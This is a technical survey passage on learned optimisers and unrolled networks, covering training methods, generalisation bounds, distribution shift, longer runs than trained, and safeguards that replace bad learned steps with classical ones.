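Long unrolls can exhaust memory before their gradients become unstable. In Song and colleagues' main experiment, the wide layer produces 5,120 outputs for each of 5,120 coordinates. Storing these for all 100 steps would take about 10 gigabytes in single precision.

Forward-mode differentiation avoids this because it does not store earlier steps. Wu and colleagues used it because they had only two settings to learn. For Song and colleagues' network, which has 15,364 weights, the method would need to store a matrix of about 79 million numbers and update it at every step.

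Shen and colleagues reduce this by tracking the derivative along a few random directions. For a direction v with random entries of ±1, they compute the slope of the loss along v and multiply it by v. The average of this product over all such directions is the exact gradient. With b directions and N weights, the expected squared error is (N − 1)/b times the squared length of the gradient. With one direction, this ratio would be over 15,000 for the wide network and 63 for the 20-unit network.

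Their convergence theorem keeps the full T-step loss and does not require a wide network. For a suitable learning rate, the average squared gradient over K training steps is at most

4C_T(N − 1)(initial loss − lowest loss)/(bK),

where C_T bounds how fast the gradient of the T-step loss can change. This constant can grow exponentially with T if the solver's steps magnify changes. The theorem also requires smooth steps, so a network with ReLU units would need a different activation function.

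A small gradient does not imply a good solver. A theorem of this kind would still hold if training left the one-weight solver stuck at w = 10.

### Training one step at a time

*Greedy Learning to Optimize with Convergence Guarantees* avoids the long product altogether. The update is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − Gₜ∇f(xₜ) + Hₜ(xₜ − xₜ₋₁),

where Gₜ and Hₜ are learned matrices, the second of which controls momentum. Training chooses both to minimise the average objective after this one step, fixes them, moves all the training problems forward and starts on the next pair. Memory on the device stays constant, and the designer can keep adding steps until the gradients are small enough.

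Each stage is also much easier to train than a whole network. If the objectives are convex and the update is linear in the learned parameters, training a stage is a convex problem. For least squares, this problem has a closed-form solution.

The guarantee on the training problems needs only a simple comparison. Write F for the average objective and L for its smoothness constant. If the learned step does at least as well on average as a gradient step of size 1/L, then

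F(xₜ₊₁) ≤ F(xₜ) − ‖∇F(xₜ)‖²/(2L).

As in the earlier descent proofs, the gradients therefore tend to zero on every training problem. A designer can check the comparison at each stage and use the gradient step if the learned step fails. Training and solving advance together, so the proof does not have to connect the convergence of one to the convergence of the other.

Good performance on the training problems may not carry over to new ones. If there are no more training problems than unknowns and the problems' starting gradients are linearly independent, a single unrestricted matrix can solve all of them in one step. The paper's proof for unseen functions relies on soft constraints, a penalty that pulls the learned matrices towards plain gradient descent as t grows. But the paper reports that dropping the penalty typically works best in practice, so the version that typically performs best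 lacks the guarantee for unseen functions. Since the method optimises only one step ahead, it may also miss sequences of steps that work well only together.

### Requiring every layer to make progress

Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023), in *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks*, keep the full unroll but add a condition for every layer:

average of ‖∇f(xₜ)‖ ≤ (1 − ε) × average of ‖∇f(xₜ₋₁)‖.

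A second version uses the distance to the solution instead of the gradient norm. The training loss is the usual loss plus, for each layer, a multiplier λₜ times the amount by which the layer violates its condition. After each weight update, the algorithm raises λₜ in proportion to the violation, or lowers it, but never below zero, if the layer more than meets the condition. Layers that keep violating their conditions therefore count more in the loss. Hadou and colleagues also add noise to the layers' inputs during training so that each layer learns to make progress from points off the usual path.

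Hadou and colleagues tested this on a ten-layer LISTA that computed sparse codes for small images. The ordinary and constrained networks ended about equally close to the target. In the ordinary network, the distance hardly changed across the intermediate layers, and training layer by layer gave a similar pattern. The constrained network approached the target gradually. When they left the first layer unconstrained, its output moved away from the target.

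With ε = 0.05, the conditions require only a 40% reduction in the average gradient norm over ten layers, so most of the final accuracy must come from the usual loss. They also apply only on average. If two problems start with gradient norms of 1 and a layer changes them to 0.1 and 1.7, the average falls by 10% and the layer satisfies its condition, although the second problem has become much worse. The resulting convergence guarantee is therefore probabilistic.

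The method assumes that some weights can satisfy all the conditions with some margin. This assumption can fail for a capped solver. In a flat direction with β/μ = 10,000, a capped step shrinks the gradient by at most 0.02%, so no weights could meet a 5% target there. The multipliers would keep growing, and the designer would have to lower ε or loosen the cap.

*Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (Hadou and Ribeiro, 2026) extends the idea to problems with constraints, such as sharing power among wireless transmitters. One network finds the best point for a given set of multipliers that penalise constraint violations, and a second network adjusts the multipliers. Layers of the first must reduce a gradient norm, and layers of the second must reduce the violations. Because each network's outputs are inputs to the other, training alternates between them. The chain of steps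 is longer than it looks because every layer of the second network runs the whole of the first.

### Which methods the training theorems cover

| Training method | What the theorem guarantees for training |
|---|---|
| Full unroll, true gradient | For wide unfolded ISTA and ADMM with few enough samples, the loss tends to zero (Shah and colleagues) |
| Full unroll, detached inputs | Song and colleagues state linear convergence to zero loss, but the theorem is false as printed |
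| Full unroll, random forward directions | The average squared gradient tends to zero if the steps are smooth (Shen and colleagues) |
| Persistent evolution strategies | The gradient estimates are unbiased for a smoothed loss; this alone does not imply convergence (Vicol and colleagues) |
| One step at a time | Gradients on the training problems tend to zero as steps are added (*Greedy Learning to Optimize with Convergence Guarantees*) |
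| Progress conditions on every layer | A stationary point of the multiplier problem nearly satisfies the conditions with high probability, under assumptions on the network and data (Hadou and colleagues) |

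## Carrying a guarantee from the training problems to new ones

Theorems about training apply to the N problems in the training set. The user wants to solve a new problem, and zero training loss does not by itself show that the solver can do so.

A solver could store the training problems together with their solutions. If the first gradient of a problem matches one in the store, the solver jumps to the stored solution. Otherwise it stays at its starting point. Its training loss is zero for any N, but it makes no progress on new problems. A second solver could use the same store but run gradient descent when it finds no match. Its training loss is also zero, so the loss gives no reason to prefer it. This matters for over-parameterised solvers because a layer with one unit for every training coordinate has room for something like this store.

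Statistical guarantees also assume that the training problems and the new problems are drawn independently from the same distribution. The strength of the guarantee depends on the range of weights that training could have produced.

### Held-out problems

Suppose the weights are already final. The designer draws 1,000 fresh problems, runs the solver for T steps on each, and counts a failure if the objective remains above a tolerance chosen beforehand. If the true failure rate is p, all 1,000 runs succeed with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That probability is 5% when p = 0.00299, and it is smaller for any larger p. So if there are no failures, the failure rate is below 0.3% at 95% confidence. In general, N successes in N runs give

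p < 1 − δ^(1/N) ≈ ln(1/δ)/N

at confidence 1 − δ. With five failures in 1,000, the same kind of calculation gives a limit of about 1.05%. Nothing here depends on convexity, the number of weights or the design of the update.

Sambharya and Stellato (2024), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, use a bound of this type for classical optimisers. They run the algorithm for a fixed number of iterations on every problem in a dataset, then solve a one-dimensional convex problem to obtain the bound. They tested the method on image deblurring, robust Kalman filtering (estimating the state of a moving system from unreliable measurements) and quadcopter control. The bounds were much tighter than worst-case bounds, which must cover the hardest problem in a class however rarely it occurs.

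Ruling out rare failures takes many test runs. Showing that fewer than one problem in a million fails takes about three million independent runs, all successful. A controller may solve a new problem every few milliseconds, but consecutive problems are nearly identical, so 1,000 in a row are much weaker evidence than 1,000 from separate flights.

Capping the step size limits how bad a failure can be, which a low failure rate alone does not. Suppose f* = 0 and success means reducing the objective to 0.1% of its starting value. If a capped solver has no failures in 1,000 tests, then at 95% confidence its failure rate is below 0.3% and its average final objective is below 0.1% + 0.3% = 0.4% of the starting value. Without the cap, rare divergent runs could make the average arbitrarily large.

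An upper limit on the failure rate calculated from test problems holds only if the designer did not use those problems to choose the weights. If the designer trains 100 solvers and keeps the one that does best on the test set, the 5% chance of error must be split among all 100, leaving 0.05% for each. If the chosen solver has no failures on the test set, the limit then rises from 0.3% to 0.76%.

### Capacity bounds

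Training chooses among far more than 100 solvers. A capacity bound extends the same correction to every set of weights that training could produce.

A simplified version shows how this works. Let the solver have K weights, each in an interval of length 1. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1 and change by at most Λ times the largest change in any weight. Place a grid over the possible weights so that every point is within h of a grid point, which takes about (1/2h)ᴷ grid points. Correcting for that many solvers, and allowing for the distance to the nearest grid point, gives

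expected loss ≤ training loss + 2Λh + √((K ln(1/2h) + ln(1/δ))/2N)

for all weights at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

ALISTA with 16 layers, for example, learns 32 scalars. If Λ = 2¹⁶, about 31,000 training problems are enough to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 at 95% confidence. The fully learned network, with two million weights, would need about 1.9 billion.

Λ can grow with the number of steps T, but the bound contains only ln Λ. If each step can double an earlier change, ln Λ grows in proportion to T, so the number of problems needed grows like KT. If no step magnifies earlier changes, Λ grows only in proportion to T, and the number of problems needed grows like K ln T. If every step shrinks earlier changes by a fixed factor, Λ stays bounded as T grows. Using separate weights for each layer further increases the number of problems needed, because K then grows with T.

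This makes very loose sensitivity bounds usable. For the one-weight solver with T = 100, the bound on sensitivity was about 10¹⁷⁶, which is far too large to use in a proof about training. Here, even with that bound, about 26,000 problems are enough for a gap of 0.1 if their minima lie between −1 and 1.

*Generalization Error Bounds for Iterative Recovery Algorithms Unfolded as Neural Networks* (Schnoor, Behboodi and Rauhut, 2021) proves capacity bounds for a broad family of networks based on ISTA. The layers can share weights in any pattern, and the step sizes and thresholds can be learned or fixed. All parameters must stay in bounded sets, and a final operation limits the length of the output. The loss is the distance between the output and the true signal.

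Their proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of networks can fit random noise. Give each training problem a random sign, +1 or −1, and find the network in the family that maximises the average of sign times loss. The Rademacher complexity R is the expected value of this maximum. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard result is

expected loss ≤ training loss + 2R + √(ln(1/δ)/2N).

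A family of stores like the one above could produce any combination of 0 and 1 losses across the problems, so R would be about ½ and the bound would be useless. Schnoor and colleagues bound R by combining grids of many different spacings. They find that the number of training signals needed grows essentially linearly with the number of parameters and with depth, which agrees with the simple count.

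Sambharya and Stellato object that capacity bounds tend to be loose or hard to compute, since they are usually meant to show how quickly the gap closes as N grows. The size of the gap is also a problem for optimisers, because their final loss may be a millionth of the initial one. Reducing the guaranteed gap from 0.1 to 0.0001 takes about a million times as many training problems.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

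A capacity bound applies the same correction to all weights. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply a smaller one if training ends near weights that the designer considered plausible in advance. Before using the training problems, the designer fixes a probability distribution P over the weights, called the prior. Training produces a second distribution Q, and the guarantee covers a solver that draws its weights at random from Q. For losses between 0 and 1, a common form is

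expected loss ≤ training loss + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ))/2N),

where both losses are averages over Q. The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P.

Suppose P gives equal probability to 1,000 combinations of step size and momentum, and there are 1,000 training problems. If Q puts all its probability on the best combination, the divergence is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 and the correction is 0.084 at 95% confidence. If Q is spread evenly over the best 100, the divergence is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 and the correction is 0.069. The second Q has the better guarantee if its average training loss is less than 0.015 above that of the first.

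Sucker and Ochs (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Optimization Algorithms*, brought this theory to learned optimisers. A diverging run can have any loss, however large, so they used bounds that allow unbounded losses. They also reduced the learning procedure to a minimisation over a single number. The bounded case shows how such a reduction can work. For a fixed λ > 0, another standard bound is

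expected loss ≤ training loss + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/8N.

The best Q for this bound gives each set of weights a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−λ × its training loss). This leaves only λ to choose, and the designer can pick it from a list fixed in advance, after correcting δ for the length of the list.

Sucker and Ochs describe an explicit trade-off between the probability of convergence and its speed. Suppose 99% of problems have a smoothness constant of 1 and the rest have 4. A step size of ¼ is safe for all of them. A step size of 1 moves four times as far in the flat directions of the common problems, but on the others it multiplies the error in the steepest direction by −3 at every step. Worst-case analysis therefore rules out the larger step, even though a probabilistic guarantee that tolerates a 1% failure rate would allow it and gain speed. Even when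 Sucker and Ochs required guaranteed convergence, their learned algorithms provably outperformed related ones designed by worst-case analysis.

In their first tests, they learned only the settings of standard algorithms. In *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (2024), Sucker, Fadili and Ochs extended the framework to neural-network updates and report provable improvements of orders of magnitude over the state of the art. Sambharya and Stellato object that both papers assume limits on exponential moments of the loss, which can be restrictive and hard to verify.

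Sambharya and Stellato instead train the solver by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound with gradient steps. After training, they sample weights from the learned distribution Q, run the solver on each problem in a dataset and use the results to calculate the final bound. They applied this to LISTA and its variants, to learned starting points for classical solvers, and to a meta-learning method. The learned optimisers' guaranteed performance was better than the measured performance of their unlearned counterparts, which is stronger evidence that learning helps than a comparison of two bounds would be.

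### Layers that make progress on average

The bounds so far treat the solver as a whole. Hadou and colleagues, whose training conditions require each layer to reduce the average gradient norm by a factor of 1 − ε, obtain a guarantee for each layer. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained layer misses its target on the full distribution by at most a margin ζ, which shrinks as the number of training problems grows. If the condition fails, the gradient norm is still at most some constant M. With Gₗ for the average gradient norm after layer l, Hadou and colleagues derive

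Gₗ ≤ (1 − δ)(1 − ε)Gₗ₋₁ + (1 − δ)ζ + δM.

Repeating this over L layers gives

G_L ≤ (1 − δ)ᴸ(1 − ε)ᴸG₀ + (1/ε)(ζ + δM/(1 − δ)).

The first term decays exponentially. The second describes a region around the stationary points that adding layers does not shrink. A companion theorem states that, as the number of layers grows, the expected smallest gradient norm so far falls to within this region, though the solver may leave the region and return.

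With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01, ζ = 0.001 and M = 1, the region extends to a gradient norm of 0.22, mostly because of δM, the allowance for failed conditions. After ten layers, the first term is still 54% of G₀.

The recursion treats each layer's failure as a fresh random event, but the randomness behind δ lies in the draw of the training problems. Once training ends, each layer either satisfies its condition or does not, and this stays the same for every later run. A simpler argument gives a better bound. The probability that any of the L conditions fails is at most Lδ, and if none fails,

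G_L ≤ (1 − ε)ᴸG₀ + ζ/ε.

With ten layers and δ = 0.001, this holds with probability at least 99%. If ζ grows like √ln(1/δ), as in the usual bounds, it rises only to about 0.0012, and the region then extends to 0.024 instead of 0.22.

Both versions still concern averages, so if the average gradient norm is 0.05, up to a tenth of the problems could have a norm of 0.5.

The 2026 extension to constrained problems applies the same recursion to its two coupled networks, the first for the solution and the second for the multipliers. Hadou and Ribeiro prove that the average violation after L layers of the second network is at most

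(1 − δ)ᴸβᴸ × initial violation + (1/(1 − β))(ζ + δM/(1 − δ)),

where β < 1 is now the factor by which each layer must reduce the violation, and δ, ζ and M refer to that network's conditions. A similar bound covers the first network, with an extra term for the difference between the multipliers it saw in training and those it receives in use. Alternating the training of the two networks keeps this difference small. A further theorem bounds the distance from the optimal value. It requires a strongly convex objective, so it does not cover the wireless power-allocation problems in the paper.

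In the main experiment, both networks had to halve their measures at every layer. The first network had four layers, enough to shrink the first term by a factor of 16, and the second had 16 layers, enough to shrink it by a factor of 65,536. On 100 new quadratic problems with 1,000 variables and 812 constraints, the average violation was 0.024%, compared with 0.553% for the same networks trained without layer conditions. The classical solver OSQP, given the same running time, had a violation of 0.059%, but its objective was within 0.39% of the optimum, while the learned solver's was 4.28% away.

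### When the distribution changes

| Guarantee | What must stay fixed | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | The weights, T, the definition of failure and the distribution | The problem drawn |
| Capacity bound | T, the family of networks and the distribution | The weights, however training chose them |
| PAC-Bayes bound | T, the prior and the distribution | The distribution over weights that training produces |
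| Layer-wise descent | The trained layers, their target rates and the distribution | The problem drawn, with a guarantee only on average |

If every training problem has the same matrix M, a problem with another matrix is outside the distribution. The adapted LISTA-CPSS network of Song and colleagues, which failed after such a change, is an example. The formula for a layer shows why we should expect such failures. Just before the threshold, entry i of the new point is

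xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢᵀm′ⱼ(x*ⱼ − xⱼ),

where m′ⱼ is column j of the new matrix. For the original matrix, the theory of LISTA-CPSS makes wᵢᵀmᵢ equal to 1, so the layer corrects entry i fully. For an unrelated random matrix with 250 rows and columns of length 1, the product is typically about 0.06 times the length of wᵢ. The correction for entry i is then no stronger than the interference from any other entry.

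Small changes to M are less harmful. In the earlier example with three non-zero entries and ν = 0.1, the error bound still shrinks at every layer if no product wᵢᵀmⱼ changes by more than 0.083 and the designer raises the thresholds to match. For larger changes, the designer can use ALISTA, which recomputes its matrix from M by formula, or a solver that learns only step sizes and receives the new matrix through the gradient.

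Hadou and colleagues extend their theorem to a shifted distribution by replacing ζ with ζ + 2Md, where d is a distance between the two distributions. In the numerical example above, a shift of d = 0.01 adds 0.4 to the region's original size of 0.22.

The assumption about d is too weak. It compares the average gradient norms at the same point under both distributions, but a layer's output also depends on the problem. Let f(y) = ½(y − x)², where x identifies the problem and the solver starts at y = 0. A layer whose output changes steeply with x could output 1 when x = 1 and −1 when x = 1.01. It would solve the first problem exactly but nearly double the gradient norm on the second, although x differs by only 0.01. The proof therefore also needs a limit on how fast the layers' outputs change with the problem.

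The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. When Hadou and colleagues added noise to the images in their sparse-coding test, the constrained LISTA's error grew slowly and the ordinary LISTA's grew much faster. Adding noise during ordinary training did not close the gap. In a second test, five-layer networks filled in the missing centres of face photographs. The constrained and ordinary networks performed about equally well on clean inputs, but the constrained network's performance declined less as the noise increased.

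*Unrolled Graph Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (Hadou and Ribeiro, 2025) varies the size of the problems instead. The networks were trained on quadratic problems with 45 constraints and 80 variables, ten of which were binary variables relaxed to intervals. Hadou and Ribeiro then varied each of these numbers. The networks trained with layer conditions beat the other learned methods in every test, in objective value and in meeting the constraints. The theorem explains little of this success, because over 14 layers the conditions required only a 25% reduction in the gradient norm and a 51% reduction in the constraint violation.

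### Rates outside the training distribution

Song, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Learning to Optimize with Theoretical Guarantees*, studied how the convergence rate worsens on unfamiliar problems. Their solver has the form that Liu and colleagues derived, with a learned step size for each coordinate and a learned bias. They assume that on every problem like those in training, the step size is exactly 1/(2β) and the bias ∇f/(2β), where β is the smoothness constant. Together these make a gradient step of size 1/β, so they are assuming that training has produced plain gradient descent. Song and colleagues call this assumption stringent in their 2025 paper.

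On an unfamiliar problem, the network receives different inputs, and its update differs from a gradient step by some vector e. The smoothness inequality then gives

f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − ‖∇f(xₜ)‖²/(2β) + (β/2)‖e‖².

The 2024 theorem for a single step follows from this if we split e into the error in the step size and the error in the bias. Each error is at most a constant times the change in the network's inputs. The objective must fall if ‖e‖ is below ‖∇f(xₜ)‖/β. Over many steps, the errors add a term that is not bounded in general, so the paper concludes that convergence is not guaranteed.

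The proofs in *Towards Robust Learning to Optimize with Theoretical Guarantees* include the stronger remark that a better-trained solver generalises less well. The inequality does not support this, because a weaker guarantee does not mean slower progress. For example, with β = 4 and f(x) = ½x², a gradient step of size ¼ from x = 1 lowers f by 0.22. If the unfamiliar inputs increase the step size to ½, the inequality no longer guarantees any decrease, but f falls by 0.375.

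Since the bound depends on how much the inputs change, Song, Lin and colleagues removed the current point from the inputs and used only gradients. They trained this model on LASSO problems and compared it with Liu and colleagues' model. The gradient-only model did better in every case when they moved the starting point by between 10 and 100 in every coordinate, and also when they shifted the objective to F(x + t). With the objective shifted by 10, it settled after about 20 steps, while the other model did not converge. However, the best relative error for either model was around 1, compared with about 10⁻⁷ in the first test.

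For a solver that uses only gradients, the two tests should give the same result, because shifting the objective is the same as shifting the starting point and relabelling the coordinates. The difference may come from an error in the printed soft-threshold formula, which uses the sign of x instead of the sign of x + t. With t = 10, a threshold of 0.1 and x = −9, the correct output is −9.1, but the printed formula gives −10. In the original coordinates, this entry becomes 0 when it should be 0.9. If the experiment used the printed formula, neither model could reach the optimum when the solution had such entries.

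### Adapting the solver to new problems

*M-L2O* (2023) updates the weights when the problems change. It trains the starting weights so that a few updates on a new task produce a good solver. An update also helps the one-weight solver, which with w = −2 left an error of 0.61 when the minimum moved to −1, compared with 0.125 for gradient descent. One training step on that problem, with a learning rate of 10, moves w to about −0.14 and reduces the error to 0.14.

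The paper reports, from theory and experiments, that adapting on tasks similar to the training tasks can improve performance on different test tasks. It leaves the convergence of the adapted solver to future work. A held-out test of such a method has to include the adaptation in every run, because a bound for the original weights does not cover the updated ones.

When the optimiser is used to train a model, generalisation also means how well that model performs on new data. In *Learning to Generalize Provably in Learning to Optimize*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) train the optimiser to prefer flat minima. They connect two measures of flatness, the second derivatives of the loss and its local entropy, which depends on the loss throughout a neighbourhood. They then add penalties based on these measures to the optimiser's training loss. Flatness can help because new data shift the loss slightly.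 If the minimum moves by 0.1, the loss at the old minimum rises by 0.005 when the curvature is 1 and by 0.5 when it is 100. But an optimiser that finds flat minima on its training tasks may still fail to converge on an unfamiliar task, so the two kinds of generalisation need separate tests.

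## Running the solver for longer than it was trained

Most guarantees for new problems cover only the T steps used in training. A user who needs a more accurate answer will want to keep the solver running. Classical methods allow this, but a learned solver may stop improving or diverge.

### What can go wrong after step T

The training loss is usually a weighted sum of the objective over steps 1 to T, though Chen and colleagues note that many sparse-coding networks are trained only on the loss at step T. In either case, behaviour after step T does not affect training. If each layer has its own weights, there is no layer T + 1, so the user must reuse an existing layer or switch to a classical method. If all steps share their weights, the solver can continue, but its network receives points and gradients that may never have occurred in training.

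Near a solution, the error in a single direction roughly follows

eₜ₊₁ = aeₜ + c,

where a is the factor by which a step multiplies the error, and c is any movement that the network still makes at the solution itself. If a = 0.9 and c = 0.001, the error stalls at 0.01. If a = 1.1 and c = 0, the error grows by 10% at every step. An error of one millionth at step T adds only about 10⁻¹² to a squared loss, so training has almost no incentive to correct it. After another 145 steps, it has grown to 1.

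The growth can take so long to show that a short test may miss it. In *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022) trained an LSTM optimiser to fit a small classifier of handwritten digits in runs of 100 steps. On the same task, it was faster than gradient descent at first but began to diverge after about 1,000 steps. A test at twice the training length, like the one by Andrychowicz and colleagues, would have missed the divergence.

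Martin and colleagues removed the decay condition from their learned correction to Nesterov's method and trained this version for 30 steps. On least squares, it could diverge in longer runs, even on problems from the training distribution. The version with the condition was trained on 10,000 steps, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the condition from that of longer training. The proof does, because it shows that the condition rules out divergence whatever the training length.

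### The 3,000-step test

Song and colleagues trained their capped solver for 100 steps and ran it for 3,000, averaging the objective over 30 random problems. It did better than gradient descent at every training learning rate they tried, from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷. Adam's objective fell quickly at first but settled above the minimum. They state that their training guarantees "do not explicitly extend to this inference optimization context".

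The cap still guarantees that the objective never rises, even at step 3,000. The solver could have stalled or become slower than gradient descent, but the experiment is useful evidence that on average it did neither.

We can also work out how such a solver behaves late in a run. As the gradient vanishes, the network's input for coordinate i approaches (x*ᵢ, 0), where x* is the solution the solver is approaching. The layers have ReLU units and no biases, so the step size tends to

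(2/β)σ(c|x*ᵢ|),

with one constant c for positive entries and another for negative ones. A designer can calculate both constants from the weights. If either is very negative, large entries with that sign will end up with tiny step sizes, and the solver will slow down there.

The comparison with Adam is weaker because Song and colleagues varied Adam's two averaging constants but fixed its learning rate at 1/β. That is a natural choice for gradient descent, but Adam divides by the recent size of the gradient, so its learning rate roughly sets how far each coordinate moves. With a fixed rate, Adam can keep stepping back and forth across the solution. A fairer test would have tuned the rate and lowered it during the run.

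### Testing each learned step

A solver without a cap needs some other protection. *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (Heaton, Chen and colleagues, 2020; published at AAAI in 2023) proposed a safeguard that checks every learned step and replaces bad ones with classical steps.

Let S be one step of a classical method, such as S(x) = x − (1/β)∇f(x). S must be an averaged operator, which moves only part of the way towards the output of a non-expansive map, as the Krasnosel'skii–Mann iteration does. The test quantity is ‖x − S(x)‖, the distance the classical step would move x. It is zero exactly at the solutions, and the solver can compute it without knowing the minimum f*. For gradient descent, it is the gradient norm divided by β.

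The designer chooses a number α below 1 and sets a reference value R to ‖x₀ − S(x₀)‖. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Compute the learned candidate y from the current point x.
2. If ‖y − S(y)‖ ≤ αR, move to y.
3. Otherwise, discard y and move to S(x).
4. If the test quantity at the new point is at most αR, lower R.

Heaton and colleagues give five rules for lowering R. The simplest sets R to the new test quantity. Others shrink it by a fixed factor, or set it to an average of past values or the largest of several recent ones. An average or maximum lets R lag behind the solver's progress, so the test quantity may rise for a few steps. Heaton and colleagues wanted this flexibility because a learned solver can get worse temporarily but still finish with a better answer.

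### A run with one rejected step

The two-coordinate solver from the opening section has curvatures 1 and 4 and a trained step size of 0.97, which diverges if repeated. Each learned step multiplies the error in the flat coordinate by 0.03 and the error in the steep one by −2.88. The fallback, gradient descent with step size ¼, multiplies these errors by 0.75 and 0 respectively.

Suppose the errors start at 1 and 0.025, α is 0.9, and R follows the simplest rule. The test quantity for errors (e₁, e₂) is √((e₁/4)² + e₂²), so R starts at 0.251.

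| Step | Test quantity of the learned candidate | Limit αR | Move | Objective minus minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.226 | Learned | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.207 | 0.065 | Gradient descent | 0.00025 |
| 3 | 0.00017 | 0.0051 | Learned | 0.0000002 |

At step 2, the learned step would have increased the steep error from 0.072 to 0.207. The fallback removes all of that error, after which the learned step is safe again. Three unguarded learned steps would have left a gap of 0.71, and three gradient descent steps would have left 0.089. The combination beats both because each method handles the direction where the other is weak. The example is favourable because, with a less exact β, the fallback would leave some of the steep error.

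### Why the safeguarded solver converges

In one of the two cases in the proof by Heaton and colleagues, the test accepts only finitely many learned steps. The solver then eventually runs the classical method alone, which converges from any starting point.

If the test accepts infinitely many points, all five rules drive R to zero, so the test quantity at those points also tends to zero. Heaton and colleagues assume that this quantity grows without limit as x goes to infinity, and under that assumption a small value means the point is close to a solution. Fallback steps cannot move the iterate further away, because an averaged operator never increases the distance to the solution set. The distance therefore tends to zero in both cases.

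Least squares with more columns than rows violates the assumption, since its set of solutions is unbounded. But the proof is easy to repair, because a small test quantity still means that a solution is near. With gradient descent as the fallback, the distance to the nearest solution is at most β/β₀ times the test quantity, where β₀ is again the smallest eigenvalue of MMᵀ.

The theorem gives no convergence rate, but we can derive one for least squares. If R follows the simplest rule and α is at least 1 − β₀/β, every accepted learned step and every fallback step multiplies the test quantity by at most α. For the Gaussian matrices considered earlier, α = 0.997 is enough. The drawback is that the test quantity can no longer rise temporarily.

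Other rules can leave the guarantee very weak. For ALISTA and LISTA, Heaton and colleagues set α to 0.99 and used a moving average that gives the newest value a weight of 0.25. Each time the test quantity falls below αR, R is then certain to fall by only 0.25%, so a tenfold reduction could take about 920 such steps. (The proof prints the factor as 0.0025 instead of 0.9975, which would make R seem to fall 400-fold each time.)

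### How often the fallback fires, and what it costs

Heaton and colleagues tested the safeguard mainly on data unlike the training set:

| Learned solver | Change from training | When the fallback fired |
|---|---|---|
| ALISTA | Twice as many non-zero entries, with larger values | Only at steps 2, 7 and 12 |
| Learned linearised ADMM | The same change, in both signal and noise | In about half the runs at step 3, and in none at step 7 |
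| LISTA for removing image noise | Salt-and-pepper noise instead of Gaussian | Intermittently after step 2 |
| Learned projected gradient for non-negative least squares | Larger solution values | Never |

In the first three tests, the unguarded solvers diverged or fell behind the classical method, while the safeguarded ones converged.

These counts cover only the trained layers. Each layer had its own weights, so after the last one Heaton and colleagues applied the fallback at every step. The experiments therefore show that a classical method can safely take over from a learned one at step T, but not how often the test would accept learned steps after that.

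The amount of computation the test adds depends on the solver. If the learned step uses the gradient, the next step can reuse the gradient computed to test y, so testing an accepted step adds almost no work. ALISTA multiplies by M and by its own matrix Wᵀ at each step, so the test's extra multiplication by Mᵀ adds about 50% more work. Rejecting a step also wastes the network evaluation. With the wide network of Song and colleagues, a rejected step would take about as much arithmetic as 20 gradient steps but make only one gradient step of progress.

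### Comparing losses directly

Vítků and colleagues proposed a simpler guard. It computes both the learned candidate and a gradient step, then moves to whichever has the lower loss. The proof is short because the new point never has a higher loss than the gradient step. With step size 1/β and the PL inequality, the gap to the minimum is multiplied by at most 1 − μ/β at every step, which is the rate guaranteed for gradient descent. The paper gives this rate with μ in the denominator, which would imply that badly conditioned problems converge fastest. Correcting the error removes the theorem's requirement that the learning rate be below 2μ.

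The comparison is harder when the loss is an average over a large dataset. Vítků and colleagues let both optimisers take ten steps on the same ten mini-batches (small random samples of the data), then compared them on ten new ones. They waited ten steps because their learned optimiser usually raised the loss at first and worked badly if the guard prevented the rise. They averaged over ten batches because noise otherwise caused inappropriate switches between the optimisers.

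Ten batches were not always enough. In one test, the guarded optimiser became unstable after about 20,000 steps, when the two candidates' losses differed by less than the noise. Using more steps and batches fixed this. Detecting a difference half as large with the same reliability generally takes four times as many batches.

In the main tests by Vítků and colleagues, the loss guard worked better than the safeguard of Heaton and colleagues. That safeguard prevented divergence on the training task but lost much of the early speed, and on convolutional networks it diverged despite a search for better settings. Vítků and colleagues say it is guaranteed to converge eventually even there, but the theorem covers only convex problems and exact test quantities. They also point out that the safeguard needs an additional gradient at every update. With mini-batches, the next step cannot reuse that gradient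 because it uses different data.

### Whose guarantee is it?

One objection to safeguards is that the convergence guarantee comes from the fallback. The theorem would still hold if the learned step produced random numbers, because the test would reject the bad ones and the solver would take a classical step instead. A convergence proof for the combined method is therefore no evidence that training achieved anything.

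The reply is that users rely on the output of the whole solver. An engineer who needs a valid control signal does not care which component computed it. This seems right about reliability, and the same objection would apply to other designs in this report. A capped solver's guarantee comes from the range of the sigmoid, and that of a solver with a fading correction comes from the base method. But the reply does not show that the solver is worth training. Showing that requires comparing it with the fallback running alone, in computing time as well as steps, and reporting the share of learned steps that the test accepted.

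Safeguards can also exclude useful behaviour. Martin and colleagues call them "possibly conservative", and Martin makes a similar criticism of fallback mechanisms in *Learning to optimize with convergence guarantees*. For example, in Heaton and colleagues' test, R never exceeds its initial value, so the test always rejects a first step that increases the gradient norm. With gradient descent as the fallback, the test would have blocked the learned correction to Nesterov's method, which began by moving up the gradient.

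### Certified solvers without a fallback

Methods from 2025 and 2026, such as the certified momentum schedules and fading corrections described earlier, build the guarantee into the update instead. Martin and colleagues' version of the fading correction also covers problems with linear constraints. It starts from projected gradient descent, which takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. The solver adjusts the learned correction so that the next point also satisfies them, so a user can stop at any step and have a usable answer.

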